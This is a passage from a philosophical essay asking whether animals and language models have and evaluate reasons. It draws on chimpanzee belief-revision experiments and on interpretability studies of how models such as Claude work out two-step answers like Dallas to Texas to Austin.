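Melis and Monsó knew of no study designed to test this, so they relied on experiments with other aims. In one from 1988, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth hid loudspeakers near wild vervet monkeys. Vervets make a "wrr" call when another group appears and a "chutter" during aggressive encounters with other groups. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's wrr when no other group was around. The listeners soon paid it little attention, though they still responded fully to wrrs from other monkeys. They also fairly quickly began to discount chutters from the monkey that had misled them. This looks like distrust of the caller rather than of one call, but Melis and Monsó admit that the listeners only paid less attention to the new call and did not ignore it completely.

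In a study of dogs by Takaoka and colleagues (2015), a person pointed to one of two containers, correctly at first, then misleadingly, then correctly again. The dogs tended to follow the pointing in the first two phases but not in the last. When a new person did the pointing in the last phase, the dogs tended to follow it, so they hadn't just lost interest. Melis and Monsó say this is compatible with the dogs' thinking that one informant is unreliable and the other isn't.

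Krachun and colleagues (2016) let chimpanzees choose between a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. Every chimpanzee in this test learnt to get the bigger grape. They did worse when a mirror made a group of grapes look more numerous, or when a filter changed a box's apparent colour, though some passed those tests too. Chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn a reversed rule such as "choose the small one to get the big one". Melis and Monsó think it more likely that the chimpanzees understood that a grape merely *seemed* big than that they had learnt such a rule. On their view, a chimpanzee that understands this is judging that some evidence is misleading.

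### The Acquisition Problem

Niederl and Virányi find Melis and Monsó's idea attractive but don't think these experiments support it. The dogs learned about the informant by following his pointing to an empty container several times. Each empty container was an overriding defeater, since it showed that food wasn't where he had pointed. Repeated disappointments can weaken the association between his pointing and food, which psychologists call *extinction*. The dogs would then hesitate when he pointed again, even if they never considered his reliability. They would follow a new person's pointing because dogs generally follow pointing and they had no bad experiences with her.

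A similar explanation could account for the grape choices. A chimpanzee that picked the big-looking grape and received a small one could learn to avoid big-looking grapes *in these boxes*. This rule is more specific than the reversed rule that chimpanzees find hard.

Niederl and Virányi call the general difficulty the *Acquisition Problem*. If an animal learns from its own repeated failures with a source that the source is unreliable, its later caution is no better evidence that it is responding to an undermining defeater than that it has merely lost an association. Researchers can't easily solve this by changing the circumstances in the final phase, because the informant, the gesture and the reward have to resemble those in training for the lesson to apply.

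People also learn from repeated failures. Tom could discover that Amy is unreliable by getting wet several times, and this wouldn't show that he had only lost an association. Niederl and Virányi can accept this, since their claim is about what an experimenter may conclude, not about what the animal is thinking. In Tom's case we have other evidence, since he might explain why he no longer trusts Amy or decline to rely on her directions to the station.

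In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) looked for something like Tom's mistrust of the directions. They tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs, who watched two people indicate which of two screens had a reward behind it. One person was always right and the other was right half the time. Both people first signalled by crouching behind a screen, then by lifting a container above it, and finally with a sound. A subject that had identified the unreliable person should have been wary of her the first time she used a new signal, while still trusting the other person.

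None of the three groups distinguished between the two people. In further tasks that set the two against each other, the subjects chose the reliable one 49.78% of the time. The subjects followed both people less as the experiment went on, and the children's trust fell most. Blakey and colleagues suggest that some subjects may have treated the pair as a single unreliable source, but add that the subjects may simply have become unsure what to do.

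This result doesn't support Melis and Monsó's proposal, but it is weak evidence that these animals can't assess a source. The subjects didn't treat the two people differently even while both were using the same signal, when an association would have been enough to tell them apart. They may never have worked out which person was misleading them, perhaps because there were only eight misleading trials. A later study found that adults do discriminate, judging by its title, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*.

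### Five experiments with chimpanzees

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) asked whether chimpanzees weigh clues of different strengths against each other. According to Nautilus, they tested groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda.

In the first experiment, one of two boxes contained food. The chimpanzee received a clue pointing to one box and chose, then received a clue pointing to the other and chose again. The strong clue was a view of the food through a glass pane, and the weak clue was the sound of something moving when the experimenter shook a box. Each chimpanzee received the clues in both orders. In the second experiment, the sound became the strong clue, and the weak one was a trail of food leading to a box. So the chimpanzees couldn't do well in both experiments just by treating the sound as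 unimportant.

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, reports that fifteen chimpanzees took part in these two experiments. In both, they were more likely to change their minds when the weak clue came first. If the order made no difference, results at least this extreme would occur less than one time in a thousand.

The researchers compared the choices with a formal model. On this model, the first choice depends on the strength of the first clue, and the second choice depends on the sum of both clues. Suppose that seeing food counts for 3 and hearing a rattle counts for 1. A chimpanzee that sees food on the left and then hears a rattle on the right has a balance of 2 in favour of the left, so it should stay. If it hears the rattle on the left first and then sees food on the right, the balance is 2 in favour of the right, so it should switch. These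 numbers are only an illustration, since the researchers estimated the strengths from the chimpanzees' choices. The data archive for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* lists four rivals to this model:

- The chimpanzee sticks with whatever the first clue supported.
- It goes by the most recent clue.
- It goes by the strongest clue and ignores the other.
- Its choices don't depend on the clues at all.

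A chimpanzee that sticks with its first clue would never switch, and one that follows the most recent clue would always switch. But a chimpanzee that notices only the strongest clue would stay or switch correctly without weighing anything.

The third experiment tested whether the chimpanzees had registered only the strongest clue. They received strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for another and none for a third, and the experimenter then took away the box with the strong evidence. A chimpanzee that had registered only the strongest clue would have had no basis for choosing between the other two. According to Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, the chimpanzees consistently picked the box with the weak evidence. So they had kept the weaker clue in mind, though they may have thought only that something had rattled in that box.

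The fourth experiment tested whether chimpanzees distinguish new evidence from old evidence repeated. They heard a clue for one box, saw food in the other, and chose. They then heard the same type of clue again and chose again. In one condition, each sound was food dropping into the box, so the second drop was a new event. In the other, the experimenter shook the box both times, so the second rattle added no information. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* reports that the chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds when the second sound carried new information. This is impressive, since a simple count of sounds would treat both conditions alike. But a second piece of food may also make a box more valuable, so a chimpanzee might switch because it expects a larger meal, not because it is more confident that the box contains food.

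### A stone in the box

The last experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, comes closest to the case of Amy. In the version with sounds, a trail of food was weak evidence that one box held food, and a rattle was stronger evidence for the other. After the chimpanzee chose the rattling box, the experimenter took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In the version with pictures, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a pane with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear pane. In both versions, the chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear pane.

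Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that nobody had really expected the chimpanzees to succeed. Cathal O'Madagain, who wasn't involved, told Live Science that this experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two don't, because the chimpanzees had to keep track of the evidence they had started with. His earlier work, which Melis and Monsó discuss, found that apes were more likely to look again before choosing when two views of a box conflicted.

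Niederl and Virányi object that the stone and the picture *override* the earlier evidence, making what the chimpanzee had heard or seen irrelevant rather than just casting doubt on it. This objection differs somewhat from the original Acquisition Problem, because it concerns what the stone shows and not how the animal learnt about it.

Suppose a box has a 50% chance of containing food and, independently, a 50% chance of containing a stone, and that it rattles if it contains either. Three of the four equally likely combinations produce a rattle, and two of those three include food, so a rattle raises the probability of food to about 67%. When the experimenter takes out a stone, the probability falls back to 50%, because the stone only undermines the evidence from the rattle. But if the chimpanzee assumes that each box contains only one thing, the stone rules out food, and the probability falls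 to zero.

The chimpanzee should switch in either case, because the food trail is still some evidence for the other box. Switching therefore can't show whether the stone was an undermining or an overriding defeater. Adding a third box that the chimpanzee had no evidence about might help. If the experimenter then removed the box with the food trail, a chimpanzee that took the stone to rule out food should prefer the third box to the one that had held the stone. A chimpanzee that took the stone only to cancel the rattle as evidence should have no preference.

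The experimenters would also have to check that chimpanzees don't just dislike boxes with stones in them. Schleihauf and colleagues included trials for this purpose, in which the stone or picture appeared without an earlier clue. Such trials can rule out an aversion, but they don't answer Niederl and Virányi, because a chimpanzee with no dislike of stones could still treat the stone as a sign that the box has no food in it.

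Even if the stone only undermines the evidence for food, there is a further problem. The calculation involves food, stones and noises, but not the idea of evidence. A chimpanzee might think that the stone made the noise, and so lose its reason for expecting food, without ever thinking of the noise *as* a reason. Melis and Monsó could reply that if a chimpanzee understands that a stone made a noise it had attributed to food, it understands that the noise was a misleading sign. The two thoughts are close, but the first is about what caused the noise, and an animal might have it without any general idea of one thing supporting another.

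Amy's case is different, because Tom can distrust what she says about the weather without having another explanation of why she said it. So an unreliable source is in one way a better test of whether an animal evaluates evidence than a stone in a box, but the Acquisition Problem is also most serious for unreliable sources.

### Two proposed tests

Niederl and Virányi suggest a way round the problem, which is to let an animal learn about a source second-hand. A person can learn from a friend that Amy is unreliable, and an animal might learn it by watching how another individual responds to Amy's signals. If the animal then hesitated the first time it dealt with Amy, its own disappointments couldn't explain the hesitation, because it wouldn't have had any. But it might have picked up the other animal's wariness of Amy, much as one nervous horse unsettles another. The experimenters would need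 to show that it distrusted Amy's signals and didn't just dislike being near her.

The other test concerns reasons for action rather than evidence. An animal can fetch food through either of two tunnels, one transparent and one opaque. Normally this difference gives it no reason to prefer either. But if a competitor is watching, the fact that a tunnel is opaque becomes a reason to use it. Niederl and Virányi call the competitor's presence a *higher-order reason* because it changes what another fact counts in favour of. The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately. The experimenters would then look at its first choice when all three came together, because it couldn't yet have learnt the right answer by trial and error.

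Chimpanzees have already done something similar. Karg and colleagues (2015) found that chimpanzees preferred to steal food from a container whose lid they knew was opaque, rather than from one whose lid looked identical but which they knew was see-through. Melis and Monsó infer that the chimpanzees thought about what evidence their competitor would have.

The tunnel test would deal well with the objection about lost associations, but it is less clear that an animal that passed it would be evaluating a reason. A dog could choose the opaque tunnel because it doesn't want the competitor to see it. It would then combine facts about tunnels and competitors sensibly, as Hurley requires of any agent with reasons, but it needn't think that one fact alters the force of another. Similarly, a gazelle might ignore rustles on windy days because it has learnt that only rustles in still air mean lions.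 The wind changes how well a rustle supports the belief that a lion is near, and the gazelle responds accordingly, but it might never have considered how good a sign a rustle is. Such animals may well grasp reasons on Niederl and Virányi's broad definition, but a critic like Alvarez would require more.

### Declining a hard question

Other experiments concern an animal's confidence in its own answer. In a 2001 study by Robert Hampton, rhesus macaques declined memory tests when they couldn't remember the relevant information. In a 2007 study by Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal, rats opted out of tests that were too difficult. A person who declined a memory test might think "I don't remember", which is a thought about her own mind, but the macaques may have declined without having such a thought.

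The philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees. He argues that the animal is uncertain but doesn't think about its uncertainty. If a macaque is only weakly inclined to pick any of the pictures in front of it, a smaller but guaranteed reward will seem more attractive. The macaque has to compare its options, but it can do this by thinking only about pictures and food. Blakey and colleagues similarly distinguish being uncertain from being aware of one's uncertainty *as* uncertainty, and say it is unclear which explains why animals look for more information before choosing.

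The same reading fits the chimpanzees that exchanged a hidden whole grape for half a grape. It also fits a version in which the chimpanzees never saw where the grape was hidden. Jones and Call varied only the number of possible hiding places, and this had the same effect on the chimpanzees' willingness to trade.

Carruthers' reading shows only that declining a test is poor evidence that macaques have thoughts about their own minds; they may still have them. It also doesn't affect Melis and Monsó's main claim, which concerns thoughts about evidence.

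### Can we assume that animals lack meta-representation?

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". This goes further than their experiments justify, since a chimpanzee could have made the same choices by thinking only about food, stones and noises. Christopher Krupenye, another psychologist who wasn't involved, is more cautious in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. He agrees that the chimpanzees are doing some kind of reflection, but has no settled view about its content, and says that chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures.

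Concluding that chimpanzees can't evaluate evidence would be just as hasty. Niederl and Virányi's objection rests on the principle that we shouldn't accept an explanation of an animal's behaviour if the evidence gives no reason to prefer it to an alternative. Their version of the principle applies whether the alternative is simpler or more sophisticated, so it doesn't justify saying that the dogs merely lost an association. Blakey and colleagues add that if reflection develops out of unreflective responses to evidence, an unreflective explanation will presumably always be available in principle. So even if chimpanzees did reflect, we might expect much the same experimental results.

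This matters for anyone who cites apes as creatures that have reasons but can't evaluate them. As with deduction, apes' lack of language alone doesn't establish that they can't evaluate reasons. Rowlands and Monsó have argued separately against making an animal's other mental capacities depend on *reflexive* thought, by which they mean thought about thoughts and other mental states. If they are right, an animal could have beliefs without reflexive thought, but some animals might still be capable of it.

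If chimpanzees do evaluate evidence, then a creature can assess its reasons without being able to state them, and philosophers who treat language as necessary for reflection are mistaken. If they don't, then a creature can remember a weak clue in case it loses a stronger one, discount a clue it has already heard, and abandon a clue after seeing a stone that undermines it, all without thinking about evidence. Korsgaard could still deny that such a creature has reasons in her sense, even though it handles evidence better than many people do. A simpler animal, such as the gazelle, would be a clearer example of having reasons without being able to evaluate them.

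## Are a language model's internal steps reasons or mere computations?

Researchers can watch what a chimpanzee does but have to guess at what led to it. With a language model, they can record every number inside the network and change any of them to see what happens. This makes a language model's workings much easier to inspect than a chimpanzee's, but it is no easier to say whether any of them amounts to a reason. Each answer comes from an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which can make it seem that the model just computes and therefore has no reasons.

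### Computing and inferring

A *computation* is, roughly, a process that turns some states into others according to a rule that one could write down. Suppose Anna adds up a restaurant bill in her head. She infers the total from the prices, and the prices are her reasons for believing the total is £43. If brains compute, as many neuroscientists believe, her brain is also carrying out a computation. Her step would then be both a computation and an inference, so calling a step a computation doesn't show that it isn't an inference. A pocket calculator can do the same sum, but nobody thinks it has reasons. We need to know whether a step is *merely* a computation, as it presumably is in the calculator.

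A more technical description of language models can lead to the same mistake. Mathematically, a language model is a *Markov kernel*, a rule that assigns to each possible input a probability for each possible output. This description is accurate, but it doesn't specify how the model gets from the input to the output, so we can't conclude from it that the model has no reasons. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recall a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds conversations by looking up the user's words in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Such a table and a network that works out its answers could be the same Markov kernel, so we can't tell from the kernel which of them we are talking to.

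Millière and Buckner also describe a *redescription fallacy*, the mistake of concluding that language models do nothing but predict tokens on the grounds that their developers first trained them to do so. Training shapes a system, but describing the training doesn't fully describe the result. Similarly, natural selection favoured gazelles that left more offspring, but it doesn't follow that gazelles do nothing but reproduce.

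Some critics speak of *reasoning zombies*, systems whose outputs look like a reasoner's but don't come from a valid process of reasoning. They conclude that a system reasons only if it goes through a valid process. Block's table shows they are right that good answers aren't enough. But "valid" can't mean *logically* valid here, because bad reasoning is still reasoning. The four tests for an inference allow for bad reasoning, and we need to look inside a language model to apply them to it.

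### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably think first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might have done something similar, or it might have memorised a sentence that mentions both cities.

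It is hard to tell what a model is computing by looking at single neurons, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a *replacement model*, which imitates the original but uses about 30 million *features* in place of its neurons. Each feature is active on only a few inputs, and these often have something recognisable in common, so the researchers could read them and give the feature a label such as "Texas" or "capital". They then traced which features influenced which others and drew the results as a diagram. In it, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make the word "Austin" more likely.

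This diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, the researchers altered the original model's internal state as it ran. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected a group of features that promote naming a capital, and the model then named capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed that group instead, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

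They also replaced Texas with California. They first ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, with the original sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence linking Dallas to Austin.

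However, the model also seems to have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues report that direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, bypassing Texas, exist alongside the two-step route. Similarly, a person who has done many geography quizzes may remember the answer and also be able to work it out.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is selective. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. So the experiment shows that a model can get from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, but not how often models answer questions in this way.

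### The same step in other models

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a later, larger test with 100 two-step questions about capitals, half involving an American state and half a country. An automated procedure found a group of features for the middle step in 97 cases. Suppressing these features made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. *ADAG* (2026) reports edits on the Dallas question itself. Editing a group of features labelled "capital city first token" led the model to answer "Texas", with a probability of 93%. It looks as though the model had found the state but could no longer go on to the capital.

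Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, covers four newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and uses a different technique called the Jacobian lens. For each word, the researchers calculate which change to the internal state would, averaged over many contexts, make the model more likely to say that word now or later. They can then measure how strongly a word is present in an internal state and replace it with another. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in its internal state, the model answered "6", though the text named neither animal.

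They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So the Dallas result wasn't peculiar to one model from 2024. In the remaining trials, the models may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have missed part of the middle step, since it only covers concepts that the model can express as a single token.

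The models apparently used the middle step, "spider", before they had arrived at the answer, "8". The researchers tested whether replacing "spider" with "ant" might have worked only because the internal state for each animal already included a trace of its answer, so that the replacement also brought in a "6". To check, they exchanged the answers directly as well. If those traces explained the successes, both kinds of exchange should have taken effect at the same depth in the network, but exchanging the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.

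In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested the Dallas question on Gemma-3-4B-it, a much smaller model that anyone can download. They replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California at the word "Dallas" in the 21st of 34 layers. The model had given "Austin" a probability of 92%, but after the swap it gave "Sacramento" 89%. Across similar questions, swaps at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time.

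They also found that in Gemma, "Texas" can be read off a second time, at the last word before the answer, where "Austin" replaces it a few layers later. The model did not use the information about the state there, even though it looks as if it were moving from "Texas" to "Austin" at that point. Information that a researcher can find inside a model may therefore have no effect on the model's output, and the only way to find out is to change that information and see whether the output changes.

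### Does "Texas" mean anything?

The first of the four tests is that the states have content. A state without content can't be a reason, because it presents no consideration. Cappelen and Dever propose that an AI system's states can have content because of facts outside the system, including its causal history. The bank in their story told Lucie that a number in the middle of the network means nothing by itself, but they don't think we should accept that this is true of every internal state.

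Millière and Buckner set out conditions that can be checked more directly. They hold that an internal state represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. There is good evidence that the Texas features meet both conditions. They are active when the sentence mentions Dallas, California features are active instead when it mentions Oakland, and replacing one set with the other changes the answer to match.

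Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy five conditions drawn from different theories of representation. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A separate program could determine from the model's internal state whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the internal state to change a piece, the model's next move changed accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that the model seems to produce its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones, though these are still rules about the board.

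A state with content must also be able to be wrong, which is part of the fourth test too. If the Texas features meant whatever activates them, they could never be wrong. The usual solution is to appeal to function, as Hurley did for animals. For a model, training takes the place of evolution, because it keeps the internal states that help the model give good answers.

Millière and Buckner suggest an experiment for finding such mistakes. When a model gives a wrong answer, researchers could check whether the corresponding internal state is also wrong, correct it, and see whether the model then answers correctly. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports a similar experiment, in which strengthening the features for the correct middle step made the correct answer more likely, even on questions the model had been getting wrong. An even better result would be to find a model that outputs "Oklahoma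 City" because its internal state represents Dallas as being in Oklahoma.

The internal state that the researchers labelled "Texas" can function as a claim, even though "Texas" is a name and names don't support conclusions. Anna's reason for saying "Austin" would be *that Dallas is in Texas*, which can be true or false. What an internal state represents depends on how the system uses it, not just on its label. The model uses this one as the answer to the question of which US state contains Dallas, so it functions as the claim that Dallas is in Texas, even if nothing inside the model has the structure of a sentence. We allowed Malcolm's dog a belief about where the cat is on much the same grounds.

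### What suppressing a premise shows

The third test requires a thinker to give up a conclusion when she loses a premise and has no other grounds for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku might seem to pass easily, because it stopped outputting "Austin" when the researchers suppressed its Dallas features.

This proves less than it seems to, because removing a cause usually removes its effect, whether or not the cause was anybody's reason. If a neuroscientist could suppress the depressive's thought that he is having fun, the depressive wouldn't go on to think about all the suffering in the world, even though his step from fun to suffering was never an inference.

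Replacing Texas with California is better evidence, because the answer changed to the one that would be correct if the new premise were true, rather than just disappearing. In the depressive's case, if the neuroscientist replaced "I am having so much fun" with "I am having so much soup", we wouldn't expect a correspondingly sensible thought about the world.

Even so, the researchers changed the premise by altering the network's internal state directly, whereas Anna gives up a premise when she learns it is false. A fairer test would be to tell the model a story in which Dallas has become part of Oklahoma, then check whether the internal state and the answer change together. The shortcut would complicate this, since a model with a direct connection from Dallas to Austin has other grounds, of a sort, for its answer.

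So the step satisfies the less demanding accounts of inference reasonably well, although this test remains partly open. Boghossian's taking condition also requires the model to take the fact about Texas to support its answer, and nobody has found anything resembling this in these experiments. Millière and Buckner call the case for reasoning in language models "somewhat tenuous" on views that require it. But as we saw, the taking condition is hard to satisfy without a regress and fits many ordinary human inferences badly, so it would be strange to insist on it only for machines.

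### Is it only association?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager argue that any thinking a language model does is associative. Perhaps "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "Texas" to "Austin" just as "salt" leads to "pepper".

The second test is relevant here because it requires a step to depend on how contents are related and to carry over to new contents. Millière and Buckner explain a related distinction from Nicholas Shea. A *content-specific* computation works only for particular contents, as when a model has learnt to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Other computations, such as inference by modus ponens, apply the same procedure to any content.

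Taken separately, the two steps in the Dallas case look like associations. The words "Dallas" and "Texas" often occur together, and the capital of Texas cannot be deduced from anything else one knows about the state. But this is equally true of Anna, who learnt her state capitals by heart. Her only reasoning is in how she puts the two facts together to answer the question, whereas a chain of associations continues regardless of the question.

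We can test for this. If "France" only triggered "Paris", replacing France with China inside a model might change "Paris" to "Beijing", but it shouldn't also lead the model to give China's answers to other questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers made the same replacement while a model completed sentences about France's capital, language and continent. Each time, the model gave the answer for China.

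In a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. So the model can use the same internal state in several ways, but either it can't do this for every subject or it sometimes does so in a form that this technique can't detect.

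A defender of the associative view can say that the model has just learnt more complicated associations. "France" together with "capital" triggers "Paris", and "France" together with "language" triggers "French". Some evidence fits this view quite well. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) found that the middle layers of the models they studied represent a *set* of possible intermediate answers, and that a simple linear transformation from one category to another can model the step to the final answer. This seems quite different from a person thinking "Texas, therefore Austin".

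However, a single transformation that takes the members of one category to their counterparts in another is more like a rule that applies only within one subject than a list of separate associations. Hurley's monkey had such a rule for rank but not for fruit, and she still thought it could have reasons. If learning enough associations of this kind gives a system something that behaves like a rule, we can't conclude that it isn't inferring just because its thinking is "associative".

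Other evidence suggests rules that are less tied to a particular subject. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Wu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to trace the values of variables through short programs. For example, if *b* has the value of *a*, and *a* is 5, then *b* is 5. The network, which was trained only for this task, began with shortcuts that depended on the content and later developed a general method that didn't.

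Kim and colleagues found a general mechanism for syllogisms in models trained on ordinary text, but world knowledge the models had learned could override it. People's prior beliefs can also override logic, making them more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they already believe its conclusion.

The claim that *all* of a model's thinking is associative is therefore too strong, but much of it may well be. In another Jacobian lens experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the replacement changed the answers to questions like the one about the author on almost every trial, but hardly affected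 the continuations. Anthropic's summary lists fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts among the things that models do without these representations.

So the same model seems to have a flexible way of using the fact that a text is in Spanish and an automatic way of continuing the text. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's description may fit the automatic way, but it fits the flexible one much less well.

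### Does a model respond correctly to evidence?

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue from what models do rather than how they do it. Put simply, they argue that anything that thinks responds correctly to its evidence, and ChatGPT doesn't, so ChatGPT doesn't think. If it doesn't think, it presumably has no reasons for its answers either.

The argument would need to show that *some* serious failure to respond to evidence persists across versions, and a collection of old mistakes can't show that. Models have made plenty of mistakes. Millière and Buckner mention that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems could still fail on variations of trick questions such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. But the reports they cite go back to 2023, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times, so a mistake made by one version is poor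 evidence about the next.

Whether a model counts as a thinker also depends on how much correctness we demand. People ignore evidence, and they get trick questions wrong because these remind them of easier ones, so it isn't clear that people would qualify if a thinker must never fail in strange or elementary ways. If getting things right often enough is sufficient, current models may qualify on many subjects.

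Stoljar and Zhang could reply that a person who ignores some evidence still responds to evidence most of the time, while ChatGPT's correct answers only *look* like responses to evidence. That would be a better argument, because it wouldn't depend on how many questions the latest model gets right. But the model's inner workings would then settle the matter, and the Dallas experiment counts against the argument. Claude 3.5 Haiku said "Austin" at least partly because of an internal state that represented Texas, and the fact that Dallas is in Texas does support that answer.

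The experiment doesn't refute them, since it involves no new evidence. The model only had to combine facts it had picked up in training. A system could be good at this but bad at changing its answers when it learns something unexpected.

### Whose reason would it be?

Even if the step through Texas is an inference, it doesn't follow that anybody made it. When Anna looks at a cup, her brain works out how far away it is from small differences between the images in her two eyes. Some psychologists call this an inference, but the differences aren't *Anna's* reasons for thinking that the cup is close, since she doesn't know about them. They explain her belief only at the sub-personal level, and the step through Texas might explain the model's answer in the same way.

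Although the internal steps take place in the network, it seems more natural to say that the conclusions belong to the characters it writes, if they belong to anyone. The network computes what follows from what, and it can do this for any character. Asked for a courtroom scene, it computes what the prosecutor would conclude from a bloodstained glove and what the defence would say about the same glove. If each of these steps gave the network itself a reason for belief, it would believe both that the defendant is guilty and that he is innocent.

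The assistant differs from the other characters because developers train the network to produce its answers and users talk to it. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar division when they say that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot built on top of it.

The experiments with the Jacobian lens offer some evidence that the assistant affects the network's internal states as well as its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model before and after the later training that turns it into an assistant. After this training, reactions that suit the assistant, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the model's internal state while it was still reading the user's message. The word "fictional" appeared when the model played a different character,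 and "BUT" appeared when the researchers started its answer for it with words that went against its preferences. The researchers say that the internal states have acquired the assistant's "point of view".

A novelist who knows her heroine well may think of how the heroine would react to a letter the novelist has received, but this doesn't make the heroine real. The novelist, however, has opinions of her own that we can contrast with the heroine's. It is unclear what in the trained network we could contrast with the assistant's point of view. Perhaps the assistant is less like a character the network represents and more like a settled way in which the network now behaves.

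If Hurley is right that an agent's actions depend on its perceptions and aims together, the assistant would also need aims to have reasons of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether chatbots have aims. They think the crucial question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation of them is that they serve goals. They find chatbots' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

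Cappelen and Dever have since defended a quicker answer, which Millière and Buckner summarise. People say, literally and reliably, that chatbots answer questions, and answering a question involves beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we are justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to chatbots without examining their internal workings.

How people talk is some evidence that the assistant has beliefs, but not enough to establish it. Drivers say that their navigation system *thinks* they are on the motorway, and Keil used a similar example to make fun of Glock. Even if the assistant does have beliefs, we would still need to know which of its internal states are among its reasons. Anna has beliefs, but most of what happens in her brain is not one of her reasons.

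A better test might be what the rest of the system can do with a state. Anna can use the fact that Dallas is in Texas to answer a quiz question, plan a journey or correct a friend, but she can't use the differences between her two retinal images for such things. If the assistant can similarly use an internal state of the model in whatever it is doing, including talking about that state, that is some reason to count the state as the assistant's.

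The middle step in a two-step question meets this standard fairly well. The researchers divided the internal state for such a step into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials on 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the first part.

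Other information in the same models seems to be available for only one task. Claude can continue a text while keeping its lines the same length, so something inside it must track the number of characters. The researchers altered the count that the lens could detect, replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties. When they asked the model how long the lines were, it answered 65 instead of 46, but it still broke its lines in the same place. The assistant apparently couldn't report the computation that determined the line breaks or use it for anything else, and I see no grounds for calling that computation anyone's reason.

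The sentence about Dallas falls somewhere between these cases. Lindsey and colleagues gave it to the model as a fragment to complete. Nobody asked the assistant anything, so an inference may have occurred in the network without being anyone's reason. If a user asks the assistant for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the assistant is trying to give the right answer, then the fact that Dallas is in Texas looks like a consideration it acts on. That depends on whether the assistant is really *trying* to do anything, which we can't learn by looking more closely at the Texas features.

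## Do the steps a model writes out give its reasons?

In the Dallas experiment, the researchers had to look for "Texas" inside the network because the model never wrote it. Many current models write out their intermediate steps, so it seems we could read their reasons there without searching the network. Suppose a user asks when two trains will meet if they start 210 km apart and travel towards each other at 80 and 60 km/h. The model writes "Together they cover 140 km an hour, and 210 divided by 140 is 1.5", then answers that they will meet after an hour and a half.

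But the line about 140 km might have any of three roles. It may be *working memory*, storing a result that the rest of the computation needs. It may state a *premise* from which the model draws its answer, in which case changing 140 to 105 should lead the model to answer "two hours". Or it may be an *explanation*, which tells the user why the answer is what it is. In a schoolchild's homework, one line often has all three roles. But a waiter's notes help him remember an order without explaining anything to the customers, and a teacher writing out a proof she has known for years doesn't need the lines to reach the theorem.

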